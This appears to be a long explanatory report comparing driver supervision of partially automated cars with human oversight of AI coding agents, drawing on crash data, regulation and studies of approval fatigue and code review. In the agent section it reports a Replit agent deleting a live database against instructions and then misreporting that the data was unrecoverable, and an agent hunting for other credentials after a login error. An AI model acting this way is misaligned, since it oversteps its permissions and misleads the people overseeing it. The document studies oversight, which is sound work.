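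Headlights are one possible explanation for the gap between Rogues with and without partial automation. Those with it were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and the gap was widest in the dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect of partial automation on lane-departure crashes. She could not fairly test its effect on rear-end crashes, because the BMWs that had it also had better emergency braking.

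Both studies compare cars that had the system with cars that did not, whether or not drivers were using it. This avoids the bias from drivers choosing easy roads for the automation, but it also makes any effect look smaller. If drivers use the system for a fifth of their motorway miles and it raises their crash rate by 25% while it is on, their overall motorway crash rate rises by only 5%. A change that small, whether an increase or a decrease, could easily go undetected in a study like this.

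These results are evidence against both a large safety benefit and a large increase in danger. Other studies that Cicchino reviews support the same conclusion. One found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's hands-free system. Another found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving by hand in similar conditions.

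David Harkey, president of the IIHS, concluded in 2024 that partial automation was a convenience, like heated seats. The cars in the 2024 study were five to 11 years old by then, and the IIHS acknowledged that newer systems might do better. By July 2026 Harkey was more favourable, telling WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he did not cite a new crash comparison. He still worried that it would encourage distraction and risky behaviour. The NTSB's report four months earlier had relied on the 2024 study and called the benefits of Level 2 systems questionable.

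### Tesla's supervised system in late 2026

The older Nissans and BMWs are a poor guide to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets and junctions. FSD had 1.7 million active paying users at the end of September 2026, counting outright buyers and subscribers but not people on free trials, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l'utile crolla del 43%* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) reports that more than three quarters of the cars Tesla delivered in North America that quarter came with FSD. Nine European Union countries had approved the system by mid-October, and a vote on wider approval was expected in December.

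The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has been investigating two kinds of failure:

- **Poor visibility.** In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into crashes in conditions such as glare and dust. It moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026, covering about 3.2 million cars and reportedly prompted by nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).
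- **Traffic violations.** In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars after reports that FSD had run red lights and turned into oncoming lanes. It was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua article carried by 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

In its visibility inquiry, NHTSA is examining whether the car detects when poor visibility is impairing its cameras and then warns the driver properly. If it doesn't, the driver gets no prompt to take over and has to notice the glare and realise how it affects the cameras.

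A crash in Fairfield, California, again drew attention to the drivers. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into closed lanes of Interstate 80, past cones, flares and flashing lights, and hit a parked patrol car. The two highway patrol officers inside were seriously injured and later released from hospital, according to NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026).

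The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. The patrol has released video of the crash, but Digital Trends notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the system was on at impact. The patrol has not released the car's model or software version. A driver in this position has a reason to blame the software, and if he was asleep, he can't know what the car was doing when it crashed. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was on.

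If his account is correct, the car failed to respond to a brightly marked closure, and the driver-monitoring system failed to wake him or stop the car in time. If FSD was off, the crash would be more like the football coach Kyle Shanahan's, in which the driver wrongly believed the car was steering.

Another crash shows why the logs matter more than the first account. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

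### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's claim that its system is up to nine times safer than human driving depends on what it is compared with. Roads make a large difference. In 2021, American interstates carried 26% of all miles driven but had only 10% of the crashes, according to figures that Cicchino cites. A little arithmetic turns this into a comparison of crash rates:

```
interstates:  10% of crashes / 26% of miles  =  0.38
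other roads:  90% of crashes / 74% of miles  =  1.22

0.38 / 1.22  =  0.32
```

A system used only on interstates would seem to prevent about two thirds of crashes compared with driving on other roads, even if it had no effect on safety, because interstates have fewer crashes. In 2024, transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's published figures for Autopilot, its older and simpler system, for this kind of difference. The gap between driving with and without Autopilot became smaller than Tesla had reported.

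This objection is weaker for FSD, because people also use it in cities. But drivers choose when to switch it on, and if they take over in heavy rain or at an awkward junction, those difficult miles count as human driving. Comparing FSD with the average American car is also unfair, because many older cars lack automatic emergency braking, which can cut rear-end crashes by up to half when combined with collision warnings. A fair test would compare FSD with people driving similar Teslas by hand, on the same roads and in the same weather.

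Even that would measure the car and driver together, so it could not show whether a good record came from a reliable car or watchful drivers.

### Why crash reports cannot settle the question

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. They must report such a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

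The 30-second rule rightly includes crashes in which the car handed over two seconds before impact or the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment, even though the automation was technically off when the car crashed. But it also includes crashes in which the driver took over calmly, drove by hand for 20 seconds and then made a mistake of his own, so the automation may not have caused a given crash in these records.

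Manufacturers also can't report crashes they don't know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum that Ford staff read. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after a month. The Mach-Es sent Ford some driving data, but the programmes that collected it were not designed to detect crashes and did not report whether the airbags had deployed.

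By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. These counts are not a reliable measure of how dangerous each system is, because a company that detects more of its crashes will report more. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data that the cars transmitted, and the NTSB concluded that crashes involving Level 2 systems are probably underreported.

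Researchers also can't turn these counts into crash rates without knowing how many miles people drove with each system on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report that mileage. The NTSB closed the request in 2026, recording NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Total mileage would help, but researchers would also need to know the type of road, the weather and something about the drivers.

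Some crash details are hidden from the public. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but the company had three entries blacked out as confidential: the description of the crash, the software version and the field about where the system is meant to operate (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

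Those missing details matter because a car might stop either because its software made a mistake or because the driver stopped responding and the system was bringing the car to a safer state. BlueCruise, for example, slows to about 6 mph or stops completely if a driver ignores all its warnings. A stop of that kind would point to a dangerous way of dealing with an unresponsive driver rather than a fault in the driving software. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in the redacted federal records.

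Even investigators with full access may find that a car recorded too little. In San Antonio, one of the Ford's recorders saved nothing about the crash, and nobody could establish why. US rules require most of the basic crash data that cars now store, such as speed and braking, but they don't require a record of whether the automation was on. NHTSA had planned to consider requiring one but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

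Better crash records would still leave out the failures that drivers caught, which researchers would also need to count to test Carlson's claim.

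## Does the same problem arise when people supervise AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with little human involvement between steps. Companies that run agents can log every action a person approved, rejected or interrupted, whereas carmakers rarely know how many mistakes drivers caught. Most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use them heavily.

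A programmer tells the agent in ordinary language what to change. The agent may propose a plan, which the programmer can approve or send back. It then reads files, edits them and runs commands, and it may stop to ask permission. When it finishes, the programmer reviews the result by reading the new code, running tests or trying out the program.

By late 2026, agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some projects are far larger. According to Anthropic, Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group there, used hundreds of agents over a weekend to translate a program into 165,000 lines of another programming language.

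### The approve button

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, which means that people scrutinize actions less when they have to approve many of them and nearly all are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

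Someone who read every harmless command carefully would still approve nearly all of them, so the 97% figure doesn't show that people have stopped reading. To test this more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

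Fatigue can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why most testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to care than a programmer at work. Anthropic also did not report whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

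Anthropic ran the study before making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users. In this mode, a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the person. The reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers blocked only six that it missed. Adding the human check would have raised the total to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point. Anthropic had an interest in this result. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

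Many users have stopped approving each step an AI agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

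Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This may be right, but a person who has switched off approvals can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if nobody watched more closely. People also interrupt for other reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

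### Code that looks fine

If people no longer approve each step, more depends on how well they review the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well 36 people who knew Python did this. Each person used an agent to write six short pieces of code, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, failed the automatic checks for another, and had a silent defect for the third, meaning that it passed the checks but was wrong.

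Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their code, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After the first round, the researchers showed them how their three solutions had done.

One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A person could expose this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

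Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Nearly everyone did some checking of their own, but often not the right kind:

| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
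|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

The largest loss came from people who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five cases, they had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

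Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed, so a camera like those in cars might not help much. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

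A visible failure seemed to make people check more carefully, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

The second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The group's low success rate is another reason for caution. Participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the failure had simply made them more careful for a while, their success rate should have fallen back to about 40%, not to 9%. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but these six people may just have been worse at finding defects.

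Seeing their results after the first round may have had a longer-lasting effect on participants. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but more of their checks revealed the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Practice could also explain some of this improvement.

A long record of reliability can't explain why the programmers missed defects, because the agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks. Programmers whose agents fail less often might miss a larger share of the defects, as people do in visual searches when targets are rare. But they might check more carefully when the code matters to them.

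### Shortcuts that developers use

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed what it produced. They rarely watched it while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

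Reviewing was often harder than they wanted. One developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. When they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review the code again, since it might have changed something else. They used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and parts of the code for anything odd.
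- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge its work.

The last shortcut gives the agent the most freedom where its supervisor is least able to catch an error. One developer released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit".

A person who relied on passing tests alone in *Looks Fine to Me* would have caught none of the silent defects.

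Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That may be true for a prototype that nobody will depend on, and some of the developers did check less for these. Another developer said he read and approved every line of code for serious projects. The interviews don't show how many errors either approach let through. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Agents have also taken on much longer tasks since the study.

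### Half a million lines in 11 days

With a large enough task, reading everything becomes impossible. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to rewrite it from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The rewrite took 11 days:

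```
535,496 lines / 11 days        =  about 49,000 lines a day
49,000 lines / 8 working hours =  about 6,100 lines an hour
                               =  about 1.7 lines a second
```

At 400 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 167 eight-hour days to read the original and more than 300 to read the roughly one million lines that the agents produced.

Sumner instead watched the agents' workflows and corrected mistakes by having the workflows changed. He relied on adversarial review, in which agents look for faults in other agents' work, and on a test suite with about a million checks (Willison, 2026). Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions.

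Sumner's team adopted the new code after it passed all the existing tests. People later found 19 regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, which the tests had not detected. The team fixed these silent failures, but nobody can know how many others remain. The new version has been running inside Claude Code since June 2026.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so this is partly a company's account of its own product. It is still good evidence that one person can direct far more work than he can read. But the project was unusually well suited to testing, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests existed before the agents wrote the new code. Someone who asks an agent for a new feature usually has neither advantage, and if the same agent writes the tests, it may repeat its own misunderstanding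 in them.

### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, agents keep asking for approval and produce more material than people can follow, so people stop examining what they approve. People also do less of the underlying work, which leaves them less able to judge it.

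They add that poor supervision could make the agents harder to supervise. Developers often train AI models on human feedback. If they treat a tired person's quick approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve, and people would then check even less.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on older automation research, including Endsley and Kiris's work on operators who are out of the loop, and on recent studies of AI users. They present no new experiment. There is fairly strong evidence that people accept AI output too readily, but the evidence that they lose skills is more mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. AI help can clearly stop learners from acquiring a skill, though.

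The claim that supervising agents gradually damages a person's judgement is an inference from this work. Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that people writing essays with AI had reduced brain connectivity, but a difference during use does not show a lasting loss of ability. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to test the same supervisors without AI before and after months of work with agents. The training loop is also an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They support it with evidence that people prefer AI models that agree with them, which shows that approval can reward the wrong thing.

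The results of *Looks Fine to Me* are weak evidence against the strongest version of their claim. People with more experience of agents were no worse at finding defects, and participants got better at it within a single session. However, the session was short, and a sample of 36 could easily be too small to detect a modest effect of experience.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as it works through a plan. Auto mode weakens this reply because it removes most requests for authorisation, but it also gives people fewer chances to see what the agent is doing.

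### Compared with cockpits and cars

People who supervise agents usually have much more time to respond than pilots and drivers do. A programmer can pause an agent and spend an hour working out what it has done. Bainbridge made the same exception for plants that operators can shut down simply and cheaply.

Programmers can also undo much of an agent's work, because they keep earlier versions of their code. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions that its models took for outside customers and estimated that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These included sending an email to a customer.

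Agents sometimes hand control back by themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Stopping to ask is similar to an announced handover, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

When an agent doesn't stop, a person can undo its mistakes only after noticing them, and errors in code can stay hidden for a long time. The billing program that ignored refunds would have worked correctly until a member got a refund. A wrong cockpit setting can also stay hidden, but a flight lasts only hours, while faulty code can run for years.

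The agent may also misreport what it has done. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. A supervisor who believed the report might not have tried to recover the data.

An autopilot has a fixed list of modes, which is why John Rushby and others could search all their combinations for surprises in advance. An agent can write and run new programs as needed, so designers can't list everything it might do. One agent at Anthropic hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Someone who knew the agent's normal behavior would have had little reason to expect this.

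Taking over can also be slow. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent partway through a task didn't work, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. Someone who continues the work by hand must first understand code they didn't write. Like a driver taking over from an automated car, a programmer has to catch up on what the system has been doing, though this may take the programmer days and the driver may have only two seconds.

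### When to take back control

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, built a mathematical model of this decision. An agent that misreads the result of a test may edit the wrong file and then be misled by the consequences, so one error makes another more likely. They represent this with a Hawkes process, a standard model of events that come in clusters:

```
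incident rate now  =  baseline rate
                      + what each past incident still adds
```

The amount that each incident adds shrinks over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent normally has 0.1 incidents an hour, and that each incident adds 0.5 to this rate, an effect that halves every hour:

| Moment | Expected incidents per hour |
|---|---|
| Before any incident | 0.10 |
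| Just after the first | 0.60 |
| Just after a second, one hour later | 0.85 |
| After four more hours without incidents | 0.15 |

If human control is worthwhile only when the rate is above 0.3, the person should take over at the first incident, stay in control through the second, and hand back just under two hours later. In the full model, the person also chooses how closely to check the work, and checking makes further incidents less likely. The model also includes a penalty for switching, which discourages the person from taking over and handing back too often.

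Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these decisions in a simulation, where it did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout. The right amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly incidents led to others. When the simulated project started under AI control, the person was in charge 46% of the time under the standard settings. That share fell to 0.9% when incidents had half as much effect on later ones, and rose to 74% when they had 1.5 times as much. Raising the cost of human control reduced the person's share, and raising the cost of switching tended to leave control with whoever had it at the start.

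Some evidence suggests that real agents' errors cluster. Yan and colleagues examined 78 coding sessions containing 52 incidents and found that knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones. The analysis was exploratory and used provisional labels, and it doesn't show that a human takeover would have prevented the later errors.

The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly, which is unrealistic for silent failures. Someone who followed the model but missed defects as often as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would see a period without incidents and hand back control while errors were still accumulating. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays in detection could make sustained supervision more valuable. A supervisor would also need a way to check whether failures are being missed, such as planting known errors to see whether anyone catches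 them.

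## Which designs and rules help people supervise better?

Each remedy addresses only some of the ways supervision fails, and most can cause new problems. For example, a camera that detects drivers looking at their phones would not have helped the captain of Flight 006, who was alert but did not know what his autopilot was doing.

### Planting errors

An airport X-ray screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb, so his daily work doesn't show whether he would notice one. Screening software therefore sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag. It then displays a message that the weapon he reported was not real, or that he missed it.

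Planting known targets in the work reveals how many a supervisor misses, which is usually the hardest number to learn. It also makes targets less rare. Suppose one in 1,000 pieces of an AI agent's work has a serious defect, and a company plants a defect in one piece in 50. The reviewer then meets a defect in about one piece in 48. In laboratory searches in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people afterwards, when targets were rare again and they got no feedback. They were less inclined to assume that nothing was there.

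Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors for people who oversee AI agents, too. They call these errors canaries and suggest that missing one could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. They have not tested this. Anthropic's dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers refused, was in effect a planted error, but Anthropic used it to measure people's attention rather than to improve it.

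A company would need to plant a lot of errors to estimate one reviewer's miss rate accurately. A reviewer who misses 10 out of 50 has a measured miss rate of 20%, but his true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. A screener might dismiss a real weapon as another test. With code, the company must remove every planted defect before anyone uses the program, and nobody can safely plant errors in a car on a public road. Mitchell and colleagues add that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to rate staff.

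### Asking for fewer approvals

A person who has to approve everything has little time for each request and little reason to expect a dangerous one. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, four of them dangerous, and its supervisor has an hour to review them. These numbers are invented:

| | Reviews everything | Reviews what a filter picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 20 |
| Dangerous requests among them | 4 | 3 |
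| Time for each | 18 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Share of those dangerous requests that the person stops | 15% | 80% |
| Dangerous requests stopped, on average | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The filter lets one dangerous request through without anyone seeing it, but the person still stops four times as many. In general, the filter helps if:

```
share of dangerous requests       share of those that
that the filter picks out    ×    the person stops

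is greater than the share the person stops when reviewing everything
```

In Anthropic's study, the reviewing model caught 89% of the dangerous commands. If it had passed those to a person instead of blocking them, the person would have needed to stop only about 15% of them to match the testers who saw every request. Blocking works better when a command is plainly dangerous, but a person is more useful when the right answer depends on what the user wants.

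Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to cut the number of approval requests. An organisation can define in advance what the agent may do without asking, and leave anything that needs no judgement to automatic checks. The agent can also finish a whole unit of work and then show all its changes at once, so the reviewer can see how they fit together. This only works for reversible changes, so the agent still has to ask before sending an email or deleting a database.

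The danger is that nobody looks at the requests the filter lets through. Sending the reviewer a small random sample of them would show how often the filter is wrong and give him some idea of what the agent normally does.

To reduce automation bias, they also propose that the reviewer write down his own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. The pathologists who did this rarely abandoned a correct estimate. It takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on the AI.

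### Handing the task back

If reliable automation dulls attention, some manual work might restore it. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with the flight simulation that Parasuraman had used to study complacency. People worked through three half-hour sessions while the computer looked after the gauges. Halfway through the second session, some of them had to take over the gauges for ten minutes. Before then, all the groups had been poor at catching the computer's failures. Afterwards, the people who had done the manual work caught significantly more failures than those who had not. Giving the task back only to people who were monitoring badly worked about as well.

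The experiment was too short to show whether people would still benefit after months of the same routine. Manual work can also add errors. If a person working by hand makes ten times as many errors as the system, doing 5% of the work by hand raises the total number of errors by 45%, and better supervision of the remaining 95% has to make up for that. Returning the task to a person is also a handover, so it should happen at a quiet moment and with plenty of warning. Pilots and reactor operators avoid both problems by doing some of their required practice in a simulator.

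### Displays of state, intention and confidence

Better displays can address automation surprise by showing what the system is doing, what it will do next, and its estimate of how likely it is to handle the situation.

Some evidence suggests that people supervise a system better when it shows how confident it is. In a 2013 simulator study, Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers supervise a self-driving car in snow. Half of the drivers saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. These drivers took control faster when they needed to than the others did, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots in a simulated icing emergency a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

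The drivers in Helldin's study used the display to decide when they could look away, which is sensible as long as the display is right. But in a silent failure, the system doesn't detect that it is failing. The Ford in Philadelphia registered a confidence of 0 out of 5 that a vehicle was ahead, so a display of how well the system was working would probably have shown nothing wrong. A driver who had learned to trust such a display might be worse off than one who had never had it.

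People can also overlook a correct display. The word HOLD appeared in green in front of the Asiana pilots, and none of them noticed. A mode change needs a signal that attracts attention, but a cockpit that signals every change will soon have too many signals.

An AI agent's plain-language summaries of its progress are easier to read than a cockpit display, but they may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking them against the raw log of the agent's actions.

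### Cameras and reminders

Driver monitoring is meant to stop people looking away from the road. A camera facing the driver estimates where their eyes or head are pointing, and a timer sets off warnings that get stronger if the driver ignores them. Older systems check only for hands on the wheel.

Under the old European rules, a system that checked only for hands on the wheel could demand little of the driver. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) reports that the system could wait until the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 15 seconds before showing a visual warning and 30 seconds before sounding an alert. It had to switch itself off only after a minute. At 120 km/h, a car travels two kilometres in a minute. Some drivers also fooled the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel.

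The best evidence on reminders comes from Volvo's test-track experiments. Reminders nearly eliminated long looks away from the road, but they were much less help to drivers who expected the car to act.

People disagree about how soon the first warning should come. Mütze, of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, wanted a limit of two seconds, or 3.5 at most. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. But the drivers in that study were steering by hand, and a short lapse is less dangerous in a car that stays in its lane by itself. A shorter limit also means more warnings, which drivers may get used to ignoring.

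Changing how the timer counts might help more than shortening it. Ford's BlueCruise timed how long the driver looked away from the road, but restarted its count whenever he glanced back. A timer could instead count down while the driver looks at the road, at the same speed as it counts up when he looks away. Over the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, such a timer would have climbed from zero to 3.2 seconds, while BlueCruise's never passed 1.6 seconds.

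### Letting the driver steer

Some cars switch off automatic steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel, while others keep it on and let the driver adjust the car's position in the lane. The second design, called shared control or cooperative steering, gives the driver a real task.

Alexandra Mueller surveyed 1,260 regular users of four systems, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Ford's and Nissan's systems allow shared steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering when the driver does. Owners watched videos of a drive in their own make of car and said what they would do:

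| Situation in the video | Owners with shared steering, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane; no clear difference in hands on the wheel |
| Passing a trailer that was touching the lane line | 26% more likely to say they would steer; 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel |
| Passing a trailer that had been weaving | 29% more likely to say they would steer; 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel |

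Mueller thinks drivers may hesitate to step in if they then have to switch the system back on. Most owners believed their own system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so the difference between the groups seems to come from habit rather than from knowing how the car works. Each group included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so hands-free driving can't easily explain the difference.

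Owners in the survey chose their cars, and people who buy Fords and Nissans may differ from people who buy Teslas. They also only said what they would do in a situation shown on video, and none of them had to catch a failure at 70 mph. Shared steering may also blur who is in charge. A driver who feels the car helping to steer might expect it to avoid obstacles too, as some of the Volvo drivers did.

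### Limits and safe stops

The remedies so far try to make the supervisor better. A manufacturer can also restrict the system to conditions in which an ordinary supervisor has enough time. Suppose a driver can first see an obstacle 100 metres ahead, and the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared:

```
distance needed  =  speed × reaction time  +  speed² / (2 × braking)
```

| Driver's reaction time | Highest speed at which the car stops in time |
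|---|---|
| 1 second | 97 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 72 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 55 km/h |

A speed limit protects drivers who are slow to react without requiring them to change, and a limit on where the system runs can keep it away from situations it handles badly. But every limit creates a boundary where the driver has to take over. The car can announce the handover well ahead of a motorway exit, but not ahead of a sudden patch of fog. Drivers may also switch off a system that holds them below the speed of the traffic.

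If the driver doesn't respond, the last resort is a safe stop. It is meant for drivers who are asleep or unconscious. But stopping in a live lane can be fatal, as it was for the two Tesla drivers in Florida and Arizona, whether or not those were fallback stops. People may also take more risks if they know the car will stop for them, which is a reason to lock out drivers who rely on this.

Stopping is usually much safer for an AI agent, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished. Its designers have to decide in advance where in a task it can safely stop.

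### UN Regulation 171

The main international rules for Level 2 cars start from a claim close to Ann Carlson's. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), warns that "the better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it and to supervise it less. The regulation came into force on 22 September 2024 and applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, but not in the United States.

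Under the original text, the car must monitor both the driver's hands and his eyes. If he looks away at more than 10 km/h, these are the latest times at which it must act:

| Time since he looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered by then at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask him to look at the road | 181 metres |
| 8 seconds | Ask more insistently, with a sound or vibration | 289 metres |
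| 13 seconds | Tell him to take control | 469 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begin a safe stop | 650 metres |

The first request for the driver to put his hands back on the wheel must come within five seconds, or ten if the car can confirm that he is watching the road. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away, a change that ETSC had asked for. If the car has to begin a safe stop more than once, the driver can't switch the system on again until he restarts the car.

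Under the regulation, a glance at the road counts if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds, the same length that restarted Ford's timer. But manufacturers must also address repeated short glances, for instance by making the driver look at the road for longer before the timer restarts. They choose the method, so the rule's effect depends a good deal on how strict the approving authority is. UNECE acknowledges that no camera can yet directly detect whether a driver's mind is on the road.

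Several other requirements address mode errors and silent failures:

- The car must show whether the system is active, and warn the driver of limits that it detects ahead.
- The manufacturer must list any limits that the system can't detect, and satisfy the authority that this doesn't make it unsafe.
- The car must have automatic emergency braking.
- Drivers can't set the system to exceed every speed limit by a fixed margin. They can still choose a higher speed themselves, but the car must show a signal, and must slow down when it detects a lower limit.

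The requirement about undetected limits matters most for silent failures and is the hardest to enforce, because a manufacturer can't list a limit it hasn't discovered.

The rules are already moving towards less driver involvement. Early in 2026, a UN working party sent new amendments to a vote planned for June. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring these systems too close to automated driving. A separate proposal in April would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without prompting drivers to hold the wheel.

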